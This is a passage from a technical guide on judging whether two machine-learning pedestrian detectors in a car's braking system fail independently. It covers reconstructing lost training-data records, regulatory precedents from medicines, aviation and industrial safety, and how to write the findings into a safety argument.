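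Measurement becomes impractical when joint failures are rare. Estimating their rate to within about 20% requires observing around 100 of them. At a rate of 6 in 10,000, that takes about 170,000 images, but at one in a million it takes 100 million. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data it would take to show that two channels' correlation is low enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, their formula gives about 2.7 million test inputs, nearly as many as testing the pair directly would take. They put the cost of labelling one driving image at between €0.78 and €22.50, so labelling 2.7 million would cost about €2 million to €61 million. Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for ordinary software, experiments can't justify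 assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

The assessor can save some of this effort by starting from known failures of A. The joint failure rate is A's failure rate multiplied by the share of A's failures that B repeats, and the assessor can measure that share by running B only on the images where A failed. If B repeated none of 300 failures, the share would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. If A fails once in 1,000 demands, the two models would then fail together less than about once in 100,000. This works only if the failures come from the current version of A and are typical of those in real use. If most of them happened in daytime, for example, the assessor could miss that B repeats most of A's failures at night.

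### What training history adds to a test

Knowing how two models were trained is most useful for inputs that nobody has tested. If the carmaker's 100,000 test images contain no snow, the coincident-failure ratio doesn't measure how often A and B fail together in snow. But if the assessor discovers that both models learned from a collection filmed only in summer, the assessor has a strong reason to test them in snow before relying on either.

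The history can also expose a fault in the test itself. If the annotators of the test images skipped pedestrians who were mostly hidden, as in the earlier example of a shared labelling guideline, the test would not count missing those pedestrians as a failure. The assessor could learn this by reading the guideline, but not by running more images through the test.

Retraining either detector can also make an old ratio out of date, and a record of the change would show that the assessor needs to repeat the test.

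Heavy overlap doesn't prove that two models fail together. Even when two EMNIST networks had the same data, design and starting method, one was right on about a quarter of the images that the other got wrong, by the formula above. If A and B had shared half their images but B had repeated none of A's failures in a large, representative test, separating their data might only have made both less accurate.

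The assessor can also try to identify which coincident failures come from difficulty alone. The 20 reference detectors from the membership test learned from other driving footage, so the share of them that misses a pedestrian is a rough estimate of θ for that image. On 45 of the 60 images, most of the reference detectors miss the pedestrian too. Sharing less data would probably not have prevented those failures, though a different kind of sensor might have. On the other 15 images, at most two of the 20 reference detectors miss the pedestrian. A cause that A and B have in common is more likely on these images, so they are the best place to look for one, although the reference detectors may differ from A and B in other ways.

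## How reconstructed evidence compares with records made at the time

A shared cause seems likely for 15 of the 60 images that A and B both got wrong. The quickest way to find it would be to read a list of B's sources, labelling vendors and pretrained model, written while the supplier was training B. Without such a record, the assessor has to rely on what can be inferred afterwards. Medicines regulators, aviation authorities and the committees that write industrial safety standards have all had to decide how far to accept evidence produced after the event.

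### What a record made at the time adds

One advantage of records made at the time is that whoever wrote them didn't yet know which answer would be convenient. A data sheet from B's training would predate the carmaker's plan to pair B with A, so its writer would have had no reason to make the two look separate. Everyone who helps to reconstruct B's history now knows that the carmaker hopes to hear there was no overlap. The data sheet's writer might still have had other motives, such as hiding footage that the supplier had no licence to use.

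A record made at the time can also cover data that someone later deleted. If one line of a data sheet showed that 300,000 of B's lost images came from a broker that also supplied the carmaker, that line would be more useful than any search of the surviving 250,000.

Records can also contain facts that were never in the images. The pixels of a street scene don't show who drew the boxes on it or which guideline they followed. The UK medicines regulator's *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (MHRA, 2018) illustrates this with the number 3.5, which is meaningless unless the record also includes the unit (milligrams), the substance (sodium chloride), the batch number (1234), the analyst's name and the date.

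A good record shows what was missing from the training data, which attribution methods cannot do. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. It never rated a problem at one packaging site above medium, and each rating looked reasonable to the person who approved it. After comparing several months of ratings, Bhandari's team found that the tool had trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and never on the packaging site's data. The team could detect the fault from the ratings but needed the training history to explain it.

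### What medicines regulators ask for

Medicines regulators have long dealt with firms that lose, tidy up or invent laboratory results. MHRA's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015) mentions recent high-profile cases of falsified data and recommends the ALCOA principles, which require data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The table applies these five principles to training data.

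| Principle | A record made during training | An account reconstructed later |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Names whoever selected and loaded the data | Names the assessor, who wasn't there |
| Legible | Stays readable for as long as anyone needs it | The same |
| Contemporaneous | Dates from the training run | Dates from the investigation |
| Original | Is the first capture of the information, or a certified copy | May rest on original files, but infers how the developer used them |
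| Accurate | Matches what the model trained on | Gives estimates, with a chance of missing something |

The 2018 guidance adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve in a reconstruction, because an assessor can't list images that nobody knows existed.

The guidance also describes how to make a record hard to fake. Staff should have synchronised clocks where they work, and access to the official record there so that they don't make rough notes and copy them out later. Firms should control the supply of blank forms, or use books with numbered pages, so that nobody can recreate a record without being noticed. Computer systems should block unauthorised changes or at least log them. MHRA doesn't expect firms to do routine forensic checks of their data, so it relies mainly on these controls and periodic audits.

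It does allow some later evidence. If an operator in a sterile area can't write without contaminating the product, a second person may record the work as it happens. The record must name both people, and the operator may countersign afterwards. The late signature is acceptable because the second person made the record at the time.

An assessor can apply all five principles to the reconstruction itself by logging each search, threshold and result during the work. That log would be a contemporaneous record of the investigation, but not of B's training.

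The draft Annex 22 to the European Union's manufacturing rules for medicines covers machine learning in more detail. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. The draft applies to models that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity and asks manufacturers to keep test data out of training.

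PIC/S's *Annex 22* suggests two ways to keep test data separate from training. A manufacturer can collect the test data only after training has finished, or set it aside before training starts. In the second case, nobody who develops or trains the model should have had access to the test data. The manufacturer should store it in one repository with access controls and an audit trail (an automatic log of who opened or changed what), with no copies elsewhere. It should also record which data it used for testing, when and how many times, and keep the access records. A small firm that can't separate its staff may let someone who might have seen the test data work on training, but only alongside a colleague who has not.

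A carmaker could keep two channels apart in the same way, by storing each team's images separately and logging every access. The logs could then show that neither team had opened the other's files, but they wouldn't reveal whether both teams had downloaded the same public photographs. The draft deals with a related problem for physical objects. If a tablet has appeared in the training data, a new photograph of it shouldn't normally go into the final test, because a different file can still show the same object.

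The draft also calls for manufacturers to hold and review a model's documentation even when a supplier trained the model. Under a rule like that, the carmaker would have asked for B's training records before using B, when the supplier might still have had them.

These provisions could change. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 the EMA expected a final text by the end of the year, but Pharmaceutical Online described the annex as still a consultation draft on 4 November. The main known dispute is about another part of the annex, which says that manufacturers should not use generative AI in critical applications. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the EMA was reassessing that position and had scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

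### Reverse engineering in aviation

Aviation offers the closest precedent for accepting reconstructed documents. Airborne software needs a chain of documents that runs from system requirements through detailed requirements to the code, with tests at each level. DO-178B, the 1992 guidance on such software, allowed developers to use reverse engineering to regenerate any of this material that was missing or inadequate. An engineer usually reads the code and writes the requirements it should have had. According to Rierson's *Reverse Engineering*, the successor document, DO-178C, defines reverse engineering to cover documents that never existed as well as lost ones.

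In 2003 the certification authorities' joint software team, CAST, set out its concerns about reverse engineering in a position paper known as CAST-18. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016) reviewed each concern for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers sometimes described only the normal process in their plans, so an authority could learn about the reverse engineering after most of the work was done. The people who knew why the code was written that way might have left. Requirements written from code might repeat it in other words, or fail to connect with what the aircraft needed.

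The study describes another danger, which also applies to training data. Programmers often insert temporary code to help find faults, and sometimes forget to remove it. An engineer working backwards from the code may write a requirement for this leftover part. A tester may then confirm that the code meets the requirement, so the leftover part no longer looks like a mistake.

The FAA study included a survey sent out in July 2010, and 162 people answered its questions about software. Roughly 30% were certifiers, and the rest worked in industry. Among the certifiers, 18% said they reject any project that uses reverse engineering. Developers reported that authorities had initially rejected fewer than 5% of such projects, and only one project never gained approval. Romanski and colleagues assume that developers persuaded the authorities by supplying more documents. Developers had to change the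 plans for most of the approved projects.

One percentage counts certifiers and the other counts projects. Both are rough, because the survey went to nearly 4,000 addresses, many people were probably on several lists, and 18% of the certifiers is only about nine people. An appendix gives a milder picture, in which most certifiers had rejected no such projects. One respondent reported 12 rejections, which the researchers attributed to a data-entry error.

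Their proposed safeguards would suit a reconstruction of training data too:

- Developers should say openly in their plans that they will use reverse engineering, and describe how.
- They should place the code under version control before anyone starts to write requirements from it.
- Experts who know what the system is meant to do should check the result, as should people who know the code.
- Reviewers should reject requirements that only paraphrase the code, because tests based on them would show only that the code does what it does.
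- If nobody can show which document came first, reviewers should assume that some reverse engineering took place.

The last of these would stop an undated data sheet from passing as a contemporaneous record.

The study also gives evidence that reconstruction can reveal problems in code that already runs and has passed informal tests. Across 13 projects with about 250,000 lines of code, engineers reported 2,064 problems that developers had to fix or should have fixed. They found 54% of these while working out the missing documents. However, the figures come from Verocel, the company that carried out the study and sells reconstruction as a service. The two projects that Romanski and colleagues used to check their proposals were also Verocel's, and authorities had already approved both. When Verocel (2009) announced the contract, Mike DeWalt, who co-wrote the study and was chief scientist at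 another firm, CSI, said that reverse engineering was widespread and that the guidance on it was misunderstood.

### The route for existing software in IEC 61508

The general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 has a similar provision. Its 2010 part on software gives three routes for reusing existing software in a safety function. Route 1S is for software developed to the standard from the start, and Route 2S is for software with a long enough record of reliable use. Route 3S is for software that meets neither condition.

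Route 3S requires a precise specification of what the software must do in its new setting, and a design description detailed enough to show that the software meets that specification. Someone must have tested and reviewed all parts of the design and code systematically. The applicant must also show that unneeded functions can't interfere, and that credible software failures have been identified and dealt with. People who had no part in writing the code can produce much of this evidence after it is written.

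The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, covers software developed elsewhere and reproduces a scale of rigour from the standard. At the lowest level, R1, evidence has few or no objective acceptance criteria, as when an engineer tests software and judges that it seems fine. R2 evidence has objective criteria that can give high confidence. R3 evidence comes from systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The suggested rigour is R1 for the two lower safety integrity levels, R2 where available for the third, and the highest available for the fourth.

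The scale is useful for sorting reconstructed evidence. Noticing that two datasets have similar file names would be R1. A search whose threshold was fixed in advance and whose recall was measured on planted copies is closer to R2. The shuffling test for a common pretrained model arguably qualifies as R3, because its false positive rate follows from a proof.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the draft of the new software part of a third edition. Voting on the draft closed in May 2025, and a standards catalogue lists it as unpublished. The draft's contents page lists an annex on justifying the claims in a component's safety manual.

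### Why a model is harder to work back from than source code

The aviation and industrial rules both rely on having the software itself. Source code contains every instruction the computer will follow, so a second engineer can check a regenerated requirement against the code line by line and test whether the software meets it.

An assessor cannot read the missing list of B's training data from its weights, though they could use the trained model to reconstruct a description of what B does. Many different training sets could have produced nearly the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a training step on one batch of records can closely imitate a step on another. A developer could therefore write a plausible training log that leaves out a record the model did train on.

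In aviation, the equivalent of reconstructing training data would be working out from source code which textbooks the programmers had read. A peculiar mistake shared by two programs, like the cosine error that several of Knight and Leveson's students made, might suggest that the programmers had read the same book, but the absence of such a mistake would give no reason to think they had read different books. Testing the code also tends to reveal errors in a regenerated requirement, whereas there may never be evidence to contradict an error in a reconstructed list of training data.

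The contrast with source code is only partial. Weights can preserve strong evidence of the pretrained model they started from, even after long further training. Where the training files survive, an assessor can read and compare them directly, as an engineer reads code. Source code, in turn, may not record the reasons for a choice. Romanski and colleagues describe a programmer who added a delay to hold an aircraft door latch open for longer. The door then worked, but the extra current heated a wire and created a fire hazard. Someone reading the code later would see the delay but could not tell whether a safety engineer had ever considered it. Recovering the reasons requires people who remember them, which is why the FAA study relies so heavily on experts. An assessor of B should likewise interview the engineers who trained it and treat what they remember as a lead to check.

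### What records get wrong

A record made at the time can still be wrong. MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018) notes that data integrity controls don't necessarily guarantee data quality, so a firm can accurately record a bad measurement. It also warns that on some simple instruments an operator can repeat a test until it gives the desired result, with little chance of detection. It says that inspectors had found the failures it addresses in practice, and that many of them led to regulatory action.

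Training records have similar weaknesses. A Pythia model published as "deduped" was probably trained on the data that hadn't been deduplicated, and on one hosting site, the licences shown for most datasets didn't match the ones their authors had chosen. A data sheet may also describe the planned training run rather than the actual one. If a loading script skipped 80,000 damaged files without reporting it, such a sheet would still list them.

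Many records made at the time name the sources of the training data but don't list its contents. Two datasets described as "public web images" could share all of their images or none. More specific names can also mislead. CityPersons and Cityscapes, for example, have different names but use the same photographs. Accurate records of the dataset names would not reveal that overlap, but a search for identical files would find it in minutes.

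The value of a record therefore depends on how often such records are wrong. Suppose B's supplier found a data sheet that listed no footage from the carmaker. Suppose also that, when footage really is shared, data sheets of this kind fail to mention it one time in five. Starting from even odds, the sheet would lower the probability of sharing to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

A negative dataset test with 80% power lowers the probability about as much as the data sheet does. Together they would lower it to about 4% if their errors are unrelated. Their errors may be related, though, because an assessor who uses the data sheet to choose which datasets to search will miss any source the sheet leaves out.

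If a record and a search disagree, the assessor should usually accept whichever one shows sharing. For example, if the sheet lists no public data but the search finds 5,000 Cityscapes photographs among B's files, and someone confirms the matches by eye, the sheet is wrong or incomplete. If the sheet lists Cityscapes but the search finds none of it, the search probably missed edited copies, or those files were among the ones lost.

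### Fixing the record while training runs

A supplier can make a record hard to alter later by committing to it. The supplier hashes every training file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single short string remains. It sends that string to a timestamping service or to the customer. Changing, adding or removing any file would change the string, so the supplier can't revise the list without being caught. A million files take about 20 rounds of pairing, so the supplier can prove that one file was on a list of that size by revealing only about 20 other hashes.

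If the supplier had done this for B and kept the individual hashes, the carmaker could have checked all 400,000 of A's images against the full million, including the 750,000 that no longer exist. A million hashes at 32 bytes each take up only 32 megabytes. The check would find only identical files, so the supplier should hash images as they arrive, before it crops or recompresses them. Keeping perceptual hashes as well would help find edited copies, though perceptual hashes reveal something about what the images look like.

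A commitment shows that the list existed by a certain date, but not that it was complete or that the supplier trained B on those files. A dishonest supplier could also commit to several lists and later produce the one that suits it. To guard against this, the customer should receive one numbered commitment for each training run and ask about any gaps in the numbering, as with the numbered pages of a laboratory notebook.

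Researchers have tried to find ways to check that a model was trained on the data listed for it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the trainer save the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. A verifier can then rerun a few of these segments and check that each leads from one saved version to the next. Computer hardware introduces small differences between runs, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that a forger can exploit that tolerance.

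*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a check based on the way models briefly fit their most recent training data better than the rest. If the trainer claims that a saved version had just trained on certain records, that version should do unusually well on them. The trainer also commits to the random seed in advance, which leaves less room to choose a convenient run. These checks caught all the attacks then known from earlier research.

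Rerunning only a sample of segments makes verification affordable but leaves a gap. If the trainer falsified a share c of the segments and the verifier reruns k of them at random, the chance of including at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If a tenth of the segments are false, rerunning 20 chosen at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one false segment, but the chance is only 18% if one in a hundred is false. A trainer who spread unlisted images evenly through the run would falsify every segment, so any rerun might reveal the images. Concentrating them in a few segments would make detection less likely.

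Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for sampling. They let a trainer prove that a model came from a committed dataset without revealing the dataset, which would suit suppliers who treat their data as a trade secret. But the proofs are slow to generate. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove.

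All of these methods, including hashes and planted markers, must be in place before training to provide evidence about it. A hash that B's supplier commits today can show only that the surviving 250,000 images haven't changed since today.

### Grading the evidence

The table ranks evidence by how well it supports a claim that two models had separate training data. The order would be different for a claim that they shared some. Identical frozen layers in two networks practically prove a common origin, regardless of the paperwork, and even a weak search is persuasive if it finds 1,000 confirmed copies. The ranking also assumes competent work, since a careful search of two complete datasets is better evidence than a careless data sheet.

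The search for copies between A and B and the tests on B itself both fall under partial data, because three-quarters of B's images are gone. The supplier's invoices and storage logs, if they survive, would rank higher because they were made at the time.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes committed during training, with parts of the run verified by an outsider | These files trained this model, and the two models' lists have no identical files | Small unlisted additions, edited copies, different photographs of one scene |
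| File hashes committed during training, without verification | The list hasn't changed since its date | Whether the list is complete and whether the developer used it |
| Contemporaneous record with access controls and an audit trail | Which sources, labellers and pretrained model the developer reported using | Honest mistakes, vague sources, one dataset under two names |
| Both datasets complete, searched with measured recall, but no training log | These files have little or no overlap of the kinds searched | Whether these files trained the models |
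| Indirect traces from the time, such as storage logs and invoices | Particular facts, such as a labelling vendor or a date | Everything the traces don't mention |
| Partial data and tests on the models, with measured recall or power | Upper limits on some kinds of overlap | Lost data, untested sources, forms of sharing the tests can't detect |
| Unaided inference, such as recollections, different company names or a search with unknown recall | A reason to investigate further | Nearly everything |

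## Writing the result into a safety argument

The carmaker wants to count B as a backup for A in its safety argument, the structured case it will submit to show that the braking system is acceptably safe. The assessor can set upper limits on some kinds of overlap and report 60 pedestrians that both detectors missed, but can say almost nothing about B's lost images. Whether the argument passes review depends largely on what the carmaker claims from these findings.

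### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "A and B both miss a pedestrian in no more than one image in 10,000". Evidence is an observation, such as a test result, and an argument step explains why the evidence supports the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones, so the argument forms a tree with evidence at the bottom. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, draw such trees in Goal Structuring Notation, which also has boxes for assumptions and for the context in which a claim holds.

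The AMLAS method provides argument templates for six stages of work on a learned component, from defining its scope to deploying it, but the templates cover only one component at a time. AMLAS requires training data to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and detectors A and B could both meet these requirements with the same photographs. The claim about the pair therefore belongs in the argument for the whole braking system, where engineers decide how reliable each detector has to be.

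*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how development documents become evidence under the automotive AI standard. In its example, developers build a road-sign detector from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, and they record their choice of model and training method in a development log. If a second channel had started from the same truck network, an assessor could discover this by comparing the two logs, but this comparison isn't possible for B because it has no log.

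Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could defeat an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, and all three apply to a claim that A and B are independent. The 60 shared misses are a rebutting defeater because they are evidence against the claim. The scene search's 40% recall at night is an undermining defeater because it makes the evidence less reliable. The fact that two models can fail together without sharing any data is an undercutting defeater because it weakens the reasoning.

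*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends making each step deductive where possible, so that the conclusion must be true if its premises are true. To get from "A and B share no training data" to "A and B fail independently", the carmaker would have to state the premise that only shared data can make them fail together, and a reviewer could then see that this premise is false.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss compares the probability of evidence e when claim c is true with its probability when c is false:

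weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A weight near zero means the evidence hardly distinguishes the two cases. The dataset test on B had a 95% chance of a negative result if B had trained on none of A's images, and a 20% chance if B had trained on 11% of them, so its weight is 0.65. The weight is only 0.06 if the alternative is that B trained on 3% of them. The copy search has a weight of zero for B's lost images unless the surviving ones are a fair sample. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating these numbers, because a rough judgement of high, medium or low is often enough to expose weak evidence.

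### A bad claim and a better one

If a carmaker writes "The channels are independent," a reviewer can't tell whether this means that the detectors were developed independently or that they fail independently. The evidence supports neither claim.

The scene search supports a much narrower claim: "At 95% confidence, at most 0.14% of B's 250,000 surviving training images show a scene that also appears in A's training images. For pedestrians at night, the limit is 12%. The contents of B's other 750,000 images are unknown."

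| Doubt | Effect on "the channels are independent" | Effect on the narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of B's images are lost | Any of them could show scenes that A learned from | None, because the claim covers only surviving images |
| B's pretrained model is unknown | It may have learned from the same ImageNet images as A's | None, because the claim doesn't cover pretraining |
| B's labelling rules are unknown | Both detectors may have learned to ignore the same people | None, because the claim is about scenes |
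| The search has weak recall | It could have missed shared scenes, especially at night | The limits allow for this only if the planted pairs were realistic |

The narrower claim avoids the first three doubts by leaving out their subjects. The carmaker still has to address those doubts elsewhere in the argument, and it can't use this claim to justify multiplying the detectors' failure rates. For that part, it needs a separate claim about how often A and B fail together, supported by the test on 100,000 images.

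A claim about joint failure should also specify the kind of failure. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example that amounts to two steps, each with a 5% chance of failing. Correlation raises the probability that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%, but lowers the probability that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.33%. Either A or B can trigger the brakes, so correlated misses are dangerous, but correlated false alarms would reduce unnecessary braking.

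*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If a defeater is justified, they have to change the argument or the system.

A safety argument should list its unresolved doubts openly. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe an example safety case for a driverless regional train. The project turned general concerns about AI into checkable requirements, with numerical thresholds where possible. It could not show that it had reduced the risk enough for several concerns, including differences between synthetic and real images and unreliability in rare situations, and Zeller and Schnitzer name these concerns. The carmaker should likewise name its unresolved doubts about B's lost images, pretrained model and labelling rules.

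### Choices when doubt remains

The TIGARS project studied the safety of autonomous road vehicles. Its technical notes, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to use experimental data to estimate the correlation where possible. The notes still recommend diversity, including different training data, development tools and sensors, but warn that it can make a system more complex and easier to attack. The carmaker has five main ways to act on this advice.

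The simplest option is to assume that A and B share whatever matters and give B no credit. This is safe because the two detectors can't both miss a pedestrian more often than the better one does. But A would then have to meet the whole safety target by itself, which may be difficult.

To give B partial credit, engineers need a figure for how often it repeats A's failures. B repeats 40% of A's misses, so a guess of 10% in the beta-factor model would have been far too low. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts reduced testing for redundant channels only if engineers verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistical model.

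The carmaker can also measure coincident failures with tests aimed at difficult conditions. These tests capture every shared cause in those conditions, but the scenes are expensive to collect and label. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team assemble the verification images and deliberately add hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. A failure rate averaged over such images would be too high for ordinary driving, so the results need careful weighting.

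Suppose that, of the 60 pedestrians both detectors missed, 42 were in 10,000 night images and 18 were in 90,000 daytime images. The joint failure rate is 42 in 10,000 at night and 2 in 10,000 by day. If 10% of the scenes a vehicle meets are at night, its overall rate is 6 in 10,000. If 30% are at night, the rate is 14 in 10,000. The carmaker must therefore state the mix of conditions its claim assumes.

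A third option is to retrain B on data that the carmaker has recorded from the start. This removes the doubts about lost images and labelling rules, but it removes the doubt about pretraining only if B starts from random weights or from a pretrained model whose training data is known and separate.

Retraining can introduce new failures even when average performance improves. The TIGARS researchers retrained a network that classified computer-network sessions as normal or malicious. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of 170,603 test sessions that it had previously got right. A retrained B might likewise start to miss some of the pedestrians that A misses. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, Adelard warns that changes to a learned component have unpredictable effects. It therefore expects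 more extensive retesting than for conventional software, and possibly a new hazard analysis.

The carmaker could instead add a different sensor or a channel that isn't learned. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, doesn't need daylight, so it should detect some people a camera can't pick out in the dark. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that adding redundant components that aren't learned may reduce the demands on the learned one.

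Adelard doubts that a conventional program could do the full task of an AI component, since engineers would probably have used that program instead. However, a backup can have a simpler task, such as detecting any solid object in the vehicle's path without identifying it. This requires another sensor and probably causes more unnecessary braking. Engineers also have to keep the backup separate from the AI component. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a safety layer that protects against failures of a learned obstacle detector. Once that layer uses information from the learned part of the system, its designers can no longer assume that the layer is free of faults, and their safety guarantee depends on an explicit independence condition.

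Finally, the carmaker can restrict where or when the vehicle drives itself. This can take effect quickly and needs no new model, but it makes the vehicle less useful. The restriction must also be enforceable. Adelard points out that software can keep a vehicle within an area using satellite positioning, but judging from an image whether the lighting is suitable is much harder and may not be feasible.

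### The decision on A and B

Suppose the carmaker's safety analysis allows both detectors to miss the same pedestrian in at most one image in 10,000. Hawkins derives a similar requirement from the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, the number of signs the vehicle passes, and the number of camera frames that show each sign.

Multiplying the failure rates of A and B, 15 and 20 in 10,000, gives 0.03 in 10,000, which appears to meet the target by a factor of more than 30. The measured rate of 6 in 10,000 is six times the target.

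The test vehicle also carried a lidar. The assessor replays its recordings of the 60 shared misses through a conventional obstacle-detection program, which detects 57 of the pedestrians. The table compares this option with the others.

| Option | Missed by every channel, per 10,000 images | Upper end of 95% interval | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give B no credit | 15 | 17.6 | No |
| Use the measured rate for A and B | 6 | 7.7 | No |
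| Recover B's records and find no sharing | 6 | 7.7 | No |
| Retrain B on separate data, optimistic case | 4.5 | 6.0 | No |
| Drive only in daylight | 2 | 3.2 | No |
| Add the lidar channel | 0.3 | 0.9 | Yes, narrowly |

The retraining figure assumes that B would stop missing all 15 pedestrians that most of the reference detectors found, and would make no new shared mistakes. Even then, the 45 misses that probably come from difficulty alone would remain. Recovering B's records might explain some of the 15 misses, but it wouldn't improve either detector's performance.

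Adding the lidar changes the decision most, but a fourth miss would have put the upper end of the interval just above the target. The interval is also calculated as if the misses were unrelated, but several may come from one drive.

The assessor therefore asks for another 100,000 images with lidar recordings, from new drives with the same mix of day and night. All three channels miss the same pedestrian in two of these images, which come from separate drives. That is a rate of 0.2 in 10,000, with an upper end of about 0.7, so the new test meets the target without relying on the first.

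The assessor rejects the claim that A and B are independent but accepts the measured claim for all three channels. The measured claim applies only to the tested software versions and to driving conditions like those in the test. The carmaker also has to show that the lidar doesn't cause too much unnecessary braking. The doubts about B's training data stay in the argument as reasons to test again before the vehicle drives in new conditions, such as snow.

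### Questions for a submitted reconstruction

An assessor may also have to review a reconstruction that someone else carried out. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, warn that people who judge safety arguments are prone to confirmation bias. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording doubts, including who raised each one, how they found it and what risk remains. They also recommend keeping rejected arguments, which can be as informative as accepted ones. Applied to training data, their criteria suggest questions such as these:

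- Who ran the reconstruction, what relevant experience did they have, and did they stand to gain from finding no overlap?
- Which versions of the models and datasets did they examine, and has anyone retrained either model since?
- Did they fix the thresholds and acceptable amount of overlap before searching, and can they prove it?
- Did they report every search, including those that failed, those they abandoned and those they added later?
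- What recall or power did they measure, and did they measure it separately for the most dangerous scenes?
- How much of each dataset survives, and why is the rest missing?
- What do they know about the pretrained models, labelling rules and synthetic data?
- Which doubts did they dismiss, and on what evidence?
- Does any part of the safety argument still multiply the two failure rates?

If nobody can show when the thresholds were fixed, the assessor can ask for the similarity scores and recalculate the overlap at several thresholds. If the recall figures look doubtful, the assessor can ask the team to repeat the search on newly planted copies.
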